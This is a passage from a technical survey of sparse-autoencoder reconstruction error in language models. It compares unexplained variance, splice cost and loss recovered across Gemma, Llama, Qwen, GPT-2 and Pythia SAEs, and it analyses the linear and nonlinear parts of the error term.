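| Gemma-2-2B, Gemma Scope | 6 | 16K | 38 | 0.226 | 0.238 |
| | 12 | 16K | 42 | 0.245 | 0.305 |
| | 22 | 16K | 38 | 0.290 | 0.301 |
| Gemma-2-9B, Gemma Scope | 9 | 128K | 49 | 0.173 | 0.180 |
| | 21 | 128K | 58 | 0.175 | 0.272 |
| | 35 | 128K | 51 | 0.221 | 0.232 |
| Gemma-3-1B, Gemma Scope 2 | 7 | 64K | 57 | 0.050 | 0.106 |
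| | 13 | 64K | 60 | 0.113 | 0.248 |
| | 22 | 64K | 62 | 0.171 | 0.232 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, Llama Scope | 6 | 128K | 35 | 0.334 | 0.339 |
| | 16 | 128K | 35 | 0.318 | 0.325 |
| | 27 | 128K | 32 | 0.360 | 0.380 |
| Qwen3-8B, Qwen-Scope, all tokens | 7 | 64K | 50 | 1.021 | 178 |
| | 18 | 64K | 50 | 0.225 | 20.8 |
| | 30 | 64K | 50 | 0.074 | 0.295 |
| Qwen3-8B, Qwen-Scope, extreme tokens removed | 7 | 64K | 50 | 0.240 | 0.247 |
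| | 18 | 64K | 50 | 0.329 | 0.337 |
| | 30 | 64K | 50 | 0.284 | 0.308 |

Excluding the extreme tokens, which the Qwen Team also left out of training, puts Qwen's content FVU in the same range as Gemma's and Llama's.

In most other rows, content FVU is only a few per cent above total FVU, because leaving out special tokens removes most of PC1's dominance. The gap is larger in the middle layers of Gemma 2, where content FVU is 25% higher in the 2B model and 56% higher in the 9B. In Gemma-3-1B, content FVU is about twice total FVU at layers 7 and 13. Comparing total FVU can therefore exaggerate a difference between models. At layer 7, Gemma-3-1B has a third of the total FVU of the most similar Gemma-2-2B SAE (0.050 against 0.150), but two-thirds of its content FVU (0.106 against 0.159).

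Comparing the released SAEs for GPT-2 and Pythia-160M by total FVU is misleading. Both models have a hidden size of 768, and each SAE has 32,768 features, of which 32 are active. On 128-token passages, total FVU is 0.177 for GPT-2 and 0.024 for Pythia, so Pythia's reconstruction looks seven times as accurate. But content FVU is similar, at 0.182 for GPT-2 and 0.194 for Pythia. Most of the difference in total FVU comes from the rescaling of GPT-2's activations.

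The choice of layer can matter as much as the choice of family. Content FVU more than doubles between layers 7 and 13 of Gemma-3-1B, and it rises by half between layers 9 and 21 of Gemma-2-9B. Total FVU barely changes between those two Gemma-2-9B layers, because PC1 holds more of the variance at layer 21. In the Gemma models and Qwen3-8B, the early layer has the lowest content FVU and the middle layer the highest. Llama-3.1-8B instead has its highest error at the late layer and its lowest at the middle layer. Llama would therefore look better relative to the other models in a study that compared only middle layers than in one that compared only early or late layers.

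### Width and L0

Wider dictionaries and higher L0 both reduce the error, by amounts large enough to reverse a comparison between families. Delisle and Tan changed one setting at a time for GPT-2:

| GPT-2 SAE | Width | L0 | Content FVU |
|---|---|---|---|
| Half the width | 1,536 | 64 | 0.176 |
| Standard | 3,072 | 64 | 0.149 |
| Double the width | 6,144 | 64 | 0.131 |
| Half the L0 | 3,072 | 32 | 0.183 |
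| Double the L0 | 3,072 | 128 | 0.113 |

Doubling the width lowered the error by 12%, and doubling L0 lowered it by 24%. The released SAEs show the same pattern, usually with smaller effects. Increasing the width from 32K to 128K features lowers content FVU by 17% in the GPT-2 SAEs and by 14% at layer 16 of Llama-3.1-8B. Increasing L0 from 50 to 100 lowers it by 16% at layer 18 of Qwen3-8B, with extreme tokens removed.

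Either Gemma-2-9B or Llama-3.1-8B can show lower reconstruction error, depending on which SAEs are compared. At the middle layer of Llama-3.1-8B, Llama Scope's 128K SAE has an L0 of 35 and a content FVU of 0.325. A Gemma-2-9B SAE with the same L0 but only 16K features has a higher content FVU, 0.386. Another Gemma-2-9B SAE, which has the same width as the Llama SAE but an L0 of 58, has a lower content FVU, 0.272.

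Matching SAEs by their published L0 isn't always reliable. JumpReLU doesn't fix the number of active features, so L0 changes with the text. One Gemma-2-9B SAE with a published L0 of 75 used 89 features per token on WikiText. The effect of width is also hard to isolate within Gemma Scope, because Lieberum and colleagues trained their 16K dictionaries on 4 billion tokens and most of the wider ones on 8 billion.

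### Training text and test conditions

An SAE's training text can change its error as much as the choice of language model can. Delisle and Tan trained an SAE on layer 21 of Gemma-2-9B, and Lieberum and colleagues trained Gemma Scope SAEs of similar width on the same layer. The 16K Gemma Scope SAEs have a content FVU of 0.386 at an L0 of 35 and 0.282 at an L0 of 127. Interpolating between these values gives about 0.33 at an L0 of 64. Delisle and Tan's SAE has an L0 of 64 and slightly fewer features, but its content FVU is 0.217. The difference between 0.33 and 0.217 is about three times the gap between Gemma-2-9B and Llama-3.1-8B under the shared recipe.

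The most likely explanation for the gap is that Delisle and Tan trained their SAE on 5 million tokens of WikiText and also tested it on WikiText. Gemma Scope's 16K SAEs were trained on 4 billion tokens of much more varied text, so their features had to cover more subjects. The SAEs also differ in their sparsity rules and treatment of special tokens, so the training text may not explain the whole gap. Delisle and Tan's SAE would probably do worse on code or other languages, so its lower error on Wikipedia doesn't make it better for general use.

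*Resurrecting the Salmon* (2025) supports this explanation with a more direct comparison between SAEs trained on text from a single domain and Gemma Scope's SAEs for Gemma-2-2B and Gemma-2-9B. The specialised SAEs explained about 15–20% more variance at every L0 tested. If that increase is relative, it would raise explained variance from 75% to 86–90%, for example, and lower FVU from 0.25 to 0.10–0.14.

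According to Alibaba Cloud's figure, Qwen-Scope's SAEs were trained on at most an eighth as much data as Gemma Scope's, so shorter training could explain some of Qwen3-8B's error. Error also depends on which version of a model the SAEs were trained on. Lieberum and colleagues applied SAEs to the replies of the instruction-tuned Gemma-2-9B and found higher FVU for those trained on the base version than for those trained on the instruction-tuned version.

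The suites' own evaluations aren't directly comparable. Lieberum and colleagues plot FVU against L0, measured on 2,048 sequences of 1,024 tokens from the same kind of text as the training data. Using text similar to the training data should make their FVU lower than Delisle and Tan's, but using longer sequences may make it higher. In Gemma-2-9B, they found that reconstruction loss starts near zero and rises quickly over the first few tokens, then more slowly. *Qwen-Scope* describes how the Qwen Team trained and filtered its SAEs, but its account of the training includes no reconstruction error.

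Studies handle token position in incompatible ways. *Decomposing The Dark Matter of Sparse Autoencoders* (2024) uses only tokens after position 200 in passages of 1,024 tokens, because earlier tokens are easier to reconstruct. Delisle and Tan's passages for the released suites end at 128 tokens, so the two tests have no positions in common. For the released Pythia-160M SAE, however, content FVU fell slightly as passages grew longer, so longer passages don't always mean higher error.

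### How much of the difference belongs to the family

Comparing Llama-3.1-8B and Gemma-2-9B using more closely matched SAEs shows how much of a gap remains. Llama Scope has only one L0 and two widths at each layer, so the comparison adjusts Gemma's results to match Llama's L0. Gemma Scope has two 128K SAEs with different L0 levels at each of the three layers tested. A line through each pair, on logarithmic scales, gives a rough estimate of Gemma's content FVU at Llama's L0. The layers are at similar depths, about 20%, 50% and 84% of the way through each model.

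| Depth | Gemma-2-9B as released | Gemma-2-9B at Llama's L0 (estimate) | Llama-3.1-8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early | 0.180 | 0.20 | 0.339 |
| Middle | 0.272 | 0.31 | 0.325 |
| Late | 0.232 | 0.26 | 0.380 |

In the middle layer, most of the gap disappears, and Llama's slightly larger hidden size could account for the rest. Llama's error remains about 70% higher than Gemma's in the early layer and about 45% higher in the late layer. The remaining differences in size are too small to explain those gaps, but either the model or the suite could. Every Llama figure comes from Llama Scope and every Gemma-2-9B figure from Gemma Scope, and the two suites used different training methods and data. Separating the effect of the model from that of the suite would require training SAEs with one recipe on early and late layers of both models, but Delisle and Tan report content FVU under their shared recipe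 only for middle layers.

Even with a shared recipe, the models differ in tokenizer, number of layers and training data as well as family, and they may have seen different amounts of Wikipedia. The content FVU comparison includes only one Llama model and one Qwen model, so it doesn't show whether others in those families would score similarly. GPT-2 is also one small, old model, and its result doesn't distinguish the effect of its design from that of its training.

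Some of the difference seems to come from the activations themselves. Delisle and Tan also rebuilt activations with principal component analysis, which involves no sparse dictionary. They used the 64 directions with the most variance after PC1, the same ones for every token. This left 34% of the content variance unexplained in Pythia-70M, 52% in both Gemma models, 54% in GPT-2, 59% in Qwen-2.5-7B, 66% in Pythia-1.4B, 69% in Llama-3.1-8B and 74% in Pythia-6.9B. Apart from GPT-2, the models fall in almost the same order when ranked by the error of SAEs with PC1 handled separately. Models whose variance is spread over more directions therefore tend to have higher SAE error. But hidden size, layer and text all affect that spread, so it isn't a fixed property of a family.

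GPT-2 is the exception. The 64 directions leave 44% of Pythia-160M's variance unexplained, and GPT-2's variance is more spread out, yet GPT-2's SAE has a slightly lower error. A sparse dictionary can use different features for each token, so it can reconstruct activations that no small, fixed set of directions covers well.

A lower error doesn't show that a model has learned more orderly features, either. *Quantifying Feature Space Universality Across Large Language Models via Sparse Autoencoders* (2024) trained SAEs on Pythia-70M and on a copy with random weights everywhere except the embedding layer. The SAEs explained 75% of the variance on average in the trained model and 71% in the random one. This four-percentage-point difference is about the same as the gap in content FVU between Gemma-2-9B and Llama-3.1-8B under Delisle and Tan's recipe.

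## What the error costs in next-token prediction

FVU gives every direction in the residual stream equal weight, whether or not the model's later layers use it. To test how much the error affects the model's predictions, researchers replace the activation with its reconstruction and measure how much worse the model predicts text. Lieberum and colleagues used this test as their main measure of Gemma Scope, although they note that researchers have not agreed on a reliable measure of SAE quality.

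### The substitution test

The researcher first runs the unmodified model on a set of texts and records the probability it assigns to every possible next token. In a second run on the same texts, the SAE encodes each token's activation x at one chosen layer, and the reconstruction x̂ replaces it. The remaining layers, with their weights unchanged, process x̂ and produce a second set of probabilities. If every token's activation is replaced, nothing in the error term can reach the output.

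Cross-entropy loss is the average of −ln p, where p is the probability the model gave to the token that actually came next. Its unit is the nat. Splice cost is the difference between the two losses:

splice cost = loss with the reconstruction − loss with the original activation

Perplexity is e raised to the power of the loss, and is roughly the number of equally likely tokens the model is choosing between. If splicing in the autoencoder's reconstruction raises the loss by 0.1 nats, perplexity is multiplied by e^0.1, an increase of about 10.5%.

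Splice cost depends only on the probability of the actual next token. Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence compares the two sets of probabilities in full. If P(t) is the original probability of token t and Q(t) its probability with the reconstruction, then

KL divergence = sum over all tokens t of P(t) × ln(P(t) ÷ Q(t))

Suppose the vocabulary has three tokens, with original probabilities of 0.5, 0.4 and 0.1, and splicing in the reconstruction changes them to 0.5, 0.1 and 0.4. If the first token comes next, the loss doesn't change, but the KL divergence between the two distributions is 0.42.

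Splice cost and KL divergence are often close over a large sample. Both average ln(P ÷ Q), but splice cost averages it over the tokens that appear in real text, while KL divergence weights tokens by the model's own probabilities. They would be equal if those probabilities perfectly matched the distribution of tokens in the text.

### Loss recovered

A splice cost of 0.1 nats is hard to judge on its own, so many researchers compare it with the damage from deleting the activation altogether:

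loss recovered = (loss after deletion − loss with the reconstruction) ÷ (loss after deletion − original loss)

A perfect reconstruction scores 100%, and one no better than deletion scores 0%. The page *gemma-2-2b · 12-gemmascope-res-16k* on Neuronpedia, an online catalogue of SAEs, gives the figures for a Gemma Scope SAE at layer 12 of Gemma-2-2B. The SAE has 16,384 features, about 80 of them active per token.

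| Layer-12 activation | Loss | KL divergence from the original |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 2.94 | 0 |
| Reconstruction | 3.05 | 0.10 |
| Deleted | 12.44 | 10.06 |

Splicing in the SAE's reconstruction increases the loss by 0.11 nats, from 2.94 to 3.05, and perplexity by about 12%. Loss recovered is (12.44 − 3.05) ÷ (12.44 − 2.94), or 98.8%, although the SAE explains only 75% of the variance.

Loss recovered is so high because deletion leaves the model with almost no information for predicting the next token. Gemma's vocabulary has about 256,000 tokens, and a model that gave every token the same probability would have a loss of ln 256,000, or 12.45. The loss after deletion is almost exactly that. Deletion probably means setting the activation to zero. Gemma's layers have no bias terms, so a residual stream of zeros stays at zero and produces equal probabilities for every token.

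Because deletion raises the loss so much, even a bad reconstruction scores well. One that raised Gemma's loss by 1 nat, multiplying its perplexity by 2.7, would still recover 89% of the loss. Any given SAE would score lower if deletion raised the loss less. If deletion gave a loss of 5 nats, for example, the SAE on Neuronpedia would recover 94.7% instead of 98.8%.

Setting each activation to the average activation would match the baseline that FVU uses, but results would still depend on where in the model the SAE is applied. Lieberum and colleagues point out that replacing the residual stream with its average harms the model's predictions far more than replacing the output of a single attention or feed-forward layer with its average, because that output is usually a small part of the stream. For the same reason, splicing in their residual-stream SAEs consistently increased the loss more than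 splicing in their SAEs for single layers' outputs. A high loss-recovered score for a residual-stream SAE may therefore reflect the baseline's high loss more than the SAE's accuracy.

### Splice cost in nine models

Delisle and Tan measured splice cost for the SAEs they trained with their shared recipe, so the results can be compared between families. The percentages below are calculated from their losses.

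| Model | Original loss | Splice cost | Cost as share of loss | Rise in perplexity | Content FVU |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-9B | 2.88 | 0.080 | 2.8% | 8.4% | 0.217 |
| GPT-2 | 3.96 | 0.081 | 2.0% | 8.4% | 0.141 |
| Gemma-2-2B | 3.11 | 0.089 | 2.9% | 9.3% | 0.208 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 2.73 | 0.089 | 3.3% | 9.3% | 0.255 |
| Pythia-1.4B | 3.19 | 0.108 | 3.4% | 11.4% | 0.227 |
| Qwen-2.5-7B | 2.51 | 0.115 | 4.6% | 12.2% | 0.330 |
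| Pythia-160M | 3.95 | 0.159 | 4.0% | 17.3% | 0.149 |
| Pythia-70M | 4.54 | 0.176 | 3.9% | 19.2% | 0.113 |
| Pythia-6.9B | 2.97 | 0.238 | 8.0% | 26.9% | 0.284 |

Splice cost is barely related to reconstruction error across these nine models. Its rank correlation is about 0.15 with content FVU and −0.08 with total FVU. Pythia-70M has the lowest content FVU but the second-highest splice cost. Qwen-2.5-7B has the highest content FVU but less than half the splice cost of Pythia-6.9B.

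GPT-2 and Pythia-160M give the clearest comparison. They have the same hidden size, almost the same original loss and similar content FVUs, but reconstruction raises the loss twice as much in Pythia-160M as in GPT-2.

The measurements cover one SAE per model and about 18,000 predictions each, so small gaps, such as those among the four smallest increases in loss, may not be reliable. The models also use different tokenizers, so their losses in nats per token are not quite comparable. But GPT-2 and Pythia have vocabularies of similar size, so tokenization is unlikely to explain a twofold difference between them.

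Pythia-6.9B's high splice cost has no obvious explanation. PC1 is not the main cause, since the splice cost is still 0.213 when Delisle and Tan handle PC1 separately. In Qwen, by contrast, handling PC1 separately lowers the splice cost from 0.115 to 0.065, the lowest of any model. The ranking by splice cost is therefore as sensitive to the training recipe as the ranking by FVU.

### Why equal errors can have different costs

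For a small error ε, the change in the model's loss is approximately

change in loss ≈ −g·ε + ½ εᵀHε

where g is the gradient, the slope of the loss in each direction, and H is the matrix that describes how the loss curves. Mean squared error uses only ε·ε and so treats all directions alike. The loss depends on the directions in which g and H are large. Two errors of the same length can therefore have very different costs, and an error along a direction that the later layers ignore costs nothing.

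Delisle and Tan set the activations' component along the second principal component to its average, which removed the variation in the direction with the most variance after PC1. This raised the loss from 3.93 to 4.22 in GPT-2 but lowered it from 2.76 to 2.67 in Gemma-2-9B, slightly improving that model's predictions on this text.

Within one model and one training method, reconstruction error predicts splice cost much better. Gao and colleagues held L0 fixed, varied only the number of features, and found that both KL divergence and splice cost followed a power law in mean squared error. The relation differed between training methods. TopK SAEs had a lower splice cost than SAEs with other sparsity rules at the same mean squared error.

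Even within one model, total FVU can rank autoencoders incorrectly by next-token loss. In Delisle and Tan's experiments on Qwen-2.5-7B, whitening the activations before training raised total FVU to 2.4 times its value without whitening, but the model's loss when using the reconstructions fell from 2.505 to 2.465. Content FVU also fell, so it ranked the two autoencoders correctly. In GPT-2, content FVU gave the wrong order, because whitening lowered it slightly but raised the loss from 4.114 to 4.136.

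The increase in next-token prediction loss seems to be spread across the error rather than concentrated in one part. *Decomposing The Dark Matter of Sparse Autoencoders* split the error in Gemma-2-9B into a part that a linear map can predict from the activation and a part it can't. It found that both parts increase the loss roughly in proportion to their size.

### The cost as lost training compute

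A language model's loss falls predictably as training compute increases. Gao and colleagues use this to express the loss added by splicing in a reconstruction in a more meaningful unit. They measure the model's loss with the reconstruction in place and estimate how much training compute would produce a model with that loss.

*Extracting concepts from GPT‑4* (2024), OpenAI's announcement of the work, reports that replacing GPT-4's activations with the reconstruction from a 16-million-feature SAE reduces its performance to that of a model trained with roughly 10% of GPT-4's pretraining compute. Measured against a baseline that deletes the activations, the same SAE recovers 98.2% of the loss. Both figures are for reconstruction at a single layer, five-sixths of the way through the model.

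The Pythia models allow a rough version of this calculation for a smaller model. Each was trained on about 300 billion tokens, so training compute is roughly proportional to the number of parameters. Pythia-6.9B has a loss of 3.205 on Delisle and Tan's text when an SAE's reconstruction replaces the activations at one layer. Pythia-1.4B, with no SAE, has a loss of 3.190. A single SAE therefore makes Pythia-6.9B predict slightly worse than a model trained with about a fifth of its compute.

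Reconstruction error degrades Pythia-1.4B less. Its loss with the reconstruction is 3.298. Linear interpolation between Pythia-160M and Pythia-1.4B, using the logarithm of size, suggests that a model trained with about three-quarters of Pythia-1.4B's compute would have the same loss. The true fraction is probably lower, because the curve of loss against size flattens as models grow.

Loss falls more slowly as models scale, so the same increase in loss from splicing in SAE reconstructions corresponds to more lost compute in a stronger model. Going from Pythia-160M to Pythia-1.4B takes about nine times the compute and lowers the loss by 0.76 nats. Going from Pythia-1.4B to Pythia-6.9B takes about five times the compute and lowers it by only 0.22 nats. Splicing raises the loss by about 0.08 nats in both GPT-2 and Gemma-2-9B, but this probably corresponds to more lost compute in Gemma.

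Few researchers report compute equivalents, because calculating them requires a series of comparable models or a well-fitted scaling curve. The measure also reflects only average prediction loss, so a model running on reconstructions may not have the same abilities as a smaller model with the same loss. It may keep some of the full model's skills and lose others that the smaller model has.

### Accuracy on benchmarks

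Question-answering tests would show more directly which abilities a model keeps with an SAE inserted, but researchers measure loss much more often. In *Low-Rank Adapting Models for Sparse Autoencoders*, Chen, Engels and Tegmark (2025) inserted an SAE and then fine-tuned the language model to work with it. This improved the model's overall performance across MMLU (school and professional subjects), HellaSwag (commonsense completion) and TruthfulQA (resistance to common misconceptions). The improvement suggests that the SAE had reduced the model's accuracy.

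*Line of Sight* (2025) reports a much larger failure in a model that processes both images and text. Replacing only the image tokens' activations with SAE reconstructions slightly reduced accuracy on visual question answering, but replacing every token's activations reduced it almost to chance, and the model no longer gave coherent answers. The researchers suspect this happened because the SAEs were trained mostly on image captions with simple instructions, while the test used more complex multiple-choice questions.

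If that explanation is right, a small increase in loss from splicing in the SAE on ordinary text is weak evidence about a task whose text looks different. The choice of tokens also matters, because a test limited to image tokens would have made the SAE look almost harmless.

Benchmark accuracy can miss reconstruction error because the score on a multiple-choice question changes only if the model's top-ranked answer changes. Suppose the model gives the correct answer a probability of 0.7, and the reconstruction lowers it to 0.4, with each of three wrong answers at 0.2. The model still gets the question right, so its score stays the same. An unchanged score is therefore weaker evidence of a good reconstruction than unchanged probabilities.

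### Several layers at once

The figures so far come from replacing the activation at one layer. Tracing how features at one layer produce features at another requires SAEs at several layers, and their combined errors can greatly increase next-token prediction loss.

Chen and colleagues inserted Llama Scope SAEs into Llama-3.1-8B. With three SAEs, at layers 10, 20 and 30, the model's total loss was 3.55 nats. With five, at every sixth layer from 6 to 30, they report a loss of almost 10 nats, which is higher than the loss from predicting each token from its overall frequency. With seven, at every fourth layer from 4 to 28, the loss was 7.83 nats. Surprisingly, five SAEs raised the loss more than seven did. The two sets use mostly different layers, so the choice of layers may matter as much as the number.

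Part of the damage could come from the start token, which carries Llama's massive activations and was left out of Llama Scope's training. Delisle and Tan trained GPT-2 SAEs without extreme tokens, and these SAEs did much more harm when they were also applied to those tokens. The same happened in other models. In Gemma-2-2B, the loss was 3.77 with an SAE trained this way and 3.04 with a standard SAE. In Qwen-2.5-7B, the corresponding losses were 2.87 and 2.50. A substitution test that includes the start token could therefore exaggerate how badly the SAEs handle ordinary text.

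*ReSAE* (Poduval, Yeung and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar test on Gemma-2-9B, using SAEs with 65,536 features and an L0 of 160. The test covered three sets of four to seven layers between layer 2 and layer 26. Replacing every activation in a set with its SAE reconstruction raised the loss by 1.59 to 2.37 nats, which makes perplexity five to eleven times as high. These SAEs use more than twice as many features per token as Delisle and Tan's, which raised the loss by 0.08 when spliced in at one layer of the same model.

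Reconstruction is harder for later SAEs in such a chain than it was in training. The first replacement changes the residual stream that the following layers process, so the next SAE receives activations unlike those it was trained on. It then adds its own error to the errors already in its input.

Poduval and colleagues found that replacing four layers of Pythia-1.4B together degraded next-token prediction much less than the sum of the effects of replacing each one alone, especially at low L0. One likely reason is that the errors overlap, since a later SAE cannot lose information that an earlier one has already lost. Single-layer measurements are therefore a poor guide to the joint effect.

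The same paper also gives an example where explained variance got worse but prediction loss improved. Its ReSAE method first predicts each chosen layer's activation from the previous chosen layer with a linear map, then trains an SAE only on what the map misses. In Pythia-1.4B, ReSAE explained 78–86% of the variance, compared with 82–90% for ordinary SAEs. Yet at L0 values of 160 and 320, the model predicted text better with all four ReSAE reconstructions in place than with the ordinary ones. In Gemma-2-9B, ReSAE roughly halved the loss added by using all the reconstructions together, to between 0.74 and 1.09 nats.

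### Are SAE errors worse than random ones?

In March 2024, Wes Gurnee compared SAE errors with random errors of the same length in GPT-2 small. For each token, he moved the activation in a random direction by the distance between the activation and its reconstruction. The SAE's reconstructions changed the model's predictions more, with a KL divergence about 2 to 4.5 times as high, depending on the layer. Correcting for shrinkage did not remove the difference. He called the SAE errors pathological because they seemed to fall in directions that were unusually harmful to the model's predictions.

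The comparison assumes that a random direction is a fair standard. A fully random error spreads its squared length evenly over all 768 dimensions of GPT-2's residual stream, but real activations vary much more in some directions than in others. Suppose the later layers respond mainly to 100 directions. A fully random error would put about 13% of its squared length there. An error with 40% of its squared length in those directions would do about three times as much damage, even if it were otherwise random. (The 100 and the 40% are invented for illustration.)

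Lee and Heimersheim (2024), in *Investigating Sensitive Directions in GPT-2*, tested this explanation with two better-matched baselines. For the first, they took a direction from the difference between two artificial activations, generated with the same mean and covariance as real ones so that they varied by the same amounts in the same directions. For the second, they used the difference between two real activations from unrelated texts. In both cases, they moved the original activation along that direction by the same distance as the SAE's error.

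An earlier baseline moved the original activation towards a randomly generated one, which partly erases the original. Lee and Heimersheim found that this changes the model's output more than adding an unrelated difference does, and their own baseline avoids this flaw.

Lee and Heimersheim reproduced Gurnee's result with fully random directions. With the matched directions, the KL divergence was generally much closer to the SAE's, and the gap almost disappeared at layer 6 across a range of SAE L0 values. But the remaining gap varied considerably between layers, and they say questions remain about why. The evidence covers only GPT-2 small, so it doesn't show whether SAE errors behave the same way in Llama, Gemma or Qwen.

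The matched baseline makes the effect of SAE errors less puzzling, but a reconstruction still changes the model's predictions several times as much as fully random noise of the same size. The result is also mildly disappointing for SAEs. If features captured what the model uses and left out mostly irrelevant detail, SAE errors should do less harm than matched random errors, but at layer 6 they do about the same amount.

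Lee and Heimersheim also scaled the errors to different lengths. At layer 6, errors from ordinary SAEs with a lower L0 had a stronger effect at the same length. A sparser SAE's error is usually larger, and each unit of it also does more damage.

End-to-end SAEs, which are trained to preserve the model's output probabilities instead of the activation, behaved differently. Their errors are long, but the KL divergence stayed low up to an error length of about 50 and then rose sharply. For comparison, two real activations at this layer are about 82 apart on average. Errors with a length of about 50 would give a poor FVU, yet they leave the model's predictions largely intact.

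### How faithful a reconstruction needs to be

It may not be right to aim for an SAE reconstruction that adds nothing to the next-token loss when spliced into the model, because some of what an SAE leaves out could be noise. Gao and colleagues found that their scaling curves fitted much better with a term for error that remains however many features the SAE has, and they suggest unstructured noise in the activations as one possible reason. Reproducing such noise would make an SAE more faithful but no easier to interpret.

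Changes in the output can also be unimportant. If a reconstruction shifts probability between two unlikely tokens, KL divergence rises, but a researcher may not care why the model gave one of them slightly more probability. On this view, splice cost is the better measure, because a fall in the probability of the correct token suggests the reconstruction has lost something useful.

Splice cost also misses changes that do matter. Suppose a model confidently repeats a common misconception, and the reconstruction makes it confidently give a different wrong answer. The probability of the correct token may stay the same, even though the features no longer explain the original mistake. KL divergence would detect this change. It also gives little weight to tokens that were very unlikely under the original model, so it is less sensitive to trivial differences than it might seem.

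Removing noise is unlikely to explain most of the increases in loss measured so far when reconstructions are spliced in. Removing noise that later layers don't use would leave the loss unchanged, and removing noise that disturbs them would lower it. A reconstruction that degrades GPT-4 to the level of a model with a tenth of its compute has either lost useful information or added distortions.

Replacing a model's activations with an SAE's reconstruction usually increases next-token loss. How much this increase matters depends on what the researcher wants from the SAE. A researcher looking for a feature that detects French text can test that feature directly, and a large loss increase elsewhere in the model may be irrelevant. But if the researcher claims that a set of features explains how the model reaches its answers, those features need to reproduce the answers, and the loss increase measures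 how much remains unexplained.

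## What the unexplained part of an activation contains

The error term could contain noise, features the SAE never learned, or distortions the SAE added. A wider dictionary might supply missing features, but it would help much less with noise. Researchers can't tell these possibilities apart from the size of the error alone, so they have looked for patterns in the error itself. The error can be large. Delisle and Tan's SAEs missed up to a third of the variance outside the first principal component, although they outperformed an adaptive form of principal component analysis with the same budget of 64 components.

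### Different quantities called dark matter

Researchers often call whatever an SAE misses "dark matter", but they measure it in incompatible ways. Shi, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks*, a survey of the field, separate three quantities:

| What researchers count | Where they measured it | Missing share |
|---|---|---|
| Activation variance that the SAE doesn't explain | A middle layer of Claude 3 Sonnet | At most 35% |
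| Influence from input to output that passes through error terms | An 18-layer model with a cross-layer transcoder | 39% |
| Prompts without a satisfying explanation | Claude 3.5 Haiku | About three-quarters |

A cross-layer transcoder is similar to an SAE, but it approximates the model's feed-forward layers instead of reconstructing its activations. With a separate transcoder for each layer and the same total number of features, 63% of the influence passed through error terms. The three shares are fractions of different totals, so the closeness of 35% and 39% is not meaningful.

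*Decoding Dark Matter* (Muhamed, Diab and Smith, 2024) uses "dark matter" in a fourth sense, for rare concepts that have no feature in the dictionary. A concept that appears once in a billion tokens adds almost nothing to the variance, so an SAE could miss thousands of such concepts and still have a low FVU.

### Splitting the error in two

In *Decomposing The Dark Matter of Sparse Autoencoders*, Engels, Smith and Tegmark study the missing activation variance. They ask how much of the error term ε a linear map can predict from the activation x, and fit two regressions (each also has a constant, omitted here):

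‖ε‖² ≈ a·x

ε ≈ Bx

The vector a predicts only the error's squared length, while the matrix B predicts the whole error term, including its direction. Engels and colleagues call Bx the linear error and the remainder, ε − Bx, the nonlinear error. They then add the linear error to the reconstruction and measure how much of the activation is still missing:

nonlinear FVU = 1 − R²(x, x̂ + Bx)

Here R² is the share of the variance in x that x̂ + Bx predicts. If an SAE has an FVU of 0.30 and B predicts half of the error, its nonlinear FVU is about 0.15.

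The test text was 300 passages of 1,024 tokens from the Pile, a large and varied text collection. Keeping only tokens after position 200 left about 247,000 activations. The researchers fitted the regressions on 150,000 of these and scored them on the other 97,000. The activations have fewer than 5,000 dimensions, so 150,000 were enough to avoid overfitting.

### How predictable the error is

Engels and colleagues report that the activation predicts 70–95% of the variation in the error's squared length. That range seems to describe most layers, since they also report low values in the first few layers and a steep drop in the last few. In Gemma-2-9B, the full activation predicted error size better than the activation's length, the number of active features or the model's loss did. Token identity was a better predictor than the full activation only in the first few layers.

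Predicting the whole error term is harder. R² ranged from 15% to 72% and fell as width or L0 increased. Shi and colleagues point out that this score is an average over the activation's coordinates, so a coordinate with very little error counts as much as one with a lot. An R² of 50% therefore doesn't mean the linear map predicts exactly half of the total squared error.

Shrinkage could make an error look linear. If every reconstruction of an activation x were exactly 0.9x, the error would be 0.1x, and a linear map would predict it perfectly. Engels and colleagues found that Gemma Scope's reconstructions were about 10% shorter than the activations. But if shrinkage explained the linear error, that error would point in nearly the same direction as x, and its cosine similarity with x was only about 0.5. Unbiased reconstructions are also shorter than the activations, so the difference in length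 doesn't by itself show shrinkage. *Resurrecting the Salmon* reports that γ, the measure of shrinkage, is close to 1 for Gemma Scope, which means there is little shrinkage.

Even without shrinkage, a linear map can always predict some of the error from the activation. When γ is 1, the error is uncorrelated with the reconstruction on average, but it is still correlated with the activation x, which is the sum of the two. Multiplying x by the FVU then predicts a share of the squared error equal to the FVU. With an FVU of 0.25, for example, a linear map can predict at least a quarter of the squared error, even if the error is pure noise. A score of 15% may therefore be weak evidence of structure in the error, while 72% is well above this minimum for most SAEs.

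### What changes as dictionaries get wider

Widening the dictionary mainly reduces the linear error. At layer 12 of Gemma-2-2B and layer 20 of Gemma-2-9B, Engels and colleagues found that nonlinear FVU stayed roughly constant as width grew at a fixed L0, but fell when L0 increased. At two other layers of each model, nonlinear FVU fell somewhat with width, although Gemma Scope has too few SAEs at those layers to confirm the trend.

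Larger SAEs also fail on mostly the same tokens as smaller ones. Engels and colleagues compared pairs of SAEs at layer 20 of Gemma-2-9B, all with an L0 near 60. Multiplying each token's squared error under the smaller SAE by one constant predicted the larger SAE's errors well, though less well when the widths were far apart. A researcher can therefore use a narrow SAE, which takes less compute, to find the tokens that a much wider one would probably reconstruct badly.

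The same pattern held for individual tokens in a sample of 100, where the linear error shrank as SAE width increased and the nonlinear error stayed about the same size. Knowing the size of the nonlinear error slightly improved forecasts of larger SAEs' errors, reducing the unexplained variance by up to 5%.

### Whether the two parts differ in kind

Linear and nonlinear error could be an arbitrary split of the same material. Engels and colleagues tested this by checking how well the activation predicts the squared length of each part. A sum of sparse, nearly perpendicular features should have a predictable squared length. For example, suppose x is the sum of two features along perpendicular unit vectors d₁ and d₂, each either off or on, with strengths of 3 and 2. If a = 3d₁ + 2d₂, then a·x equals the squared length of x, which is 9 when only d₁ is on, 4 when only d₂ is on, and 13 when both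 are.

Across 329 SAEs, the squared length of the activation was almost perfectly predictable, and the squared length of the nonlinear error was notably less predictable than that of the linear error. This suggests that the nonlinear error contains fewer unlearned features. But the test favors the linear error, which is a linear map Bx of the activation x. If x is a sparse sum of features, Bx is a sparse sum too.

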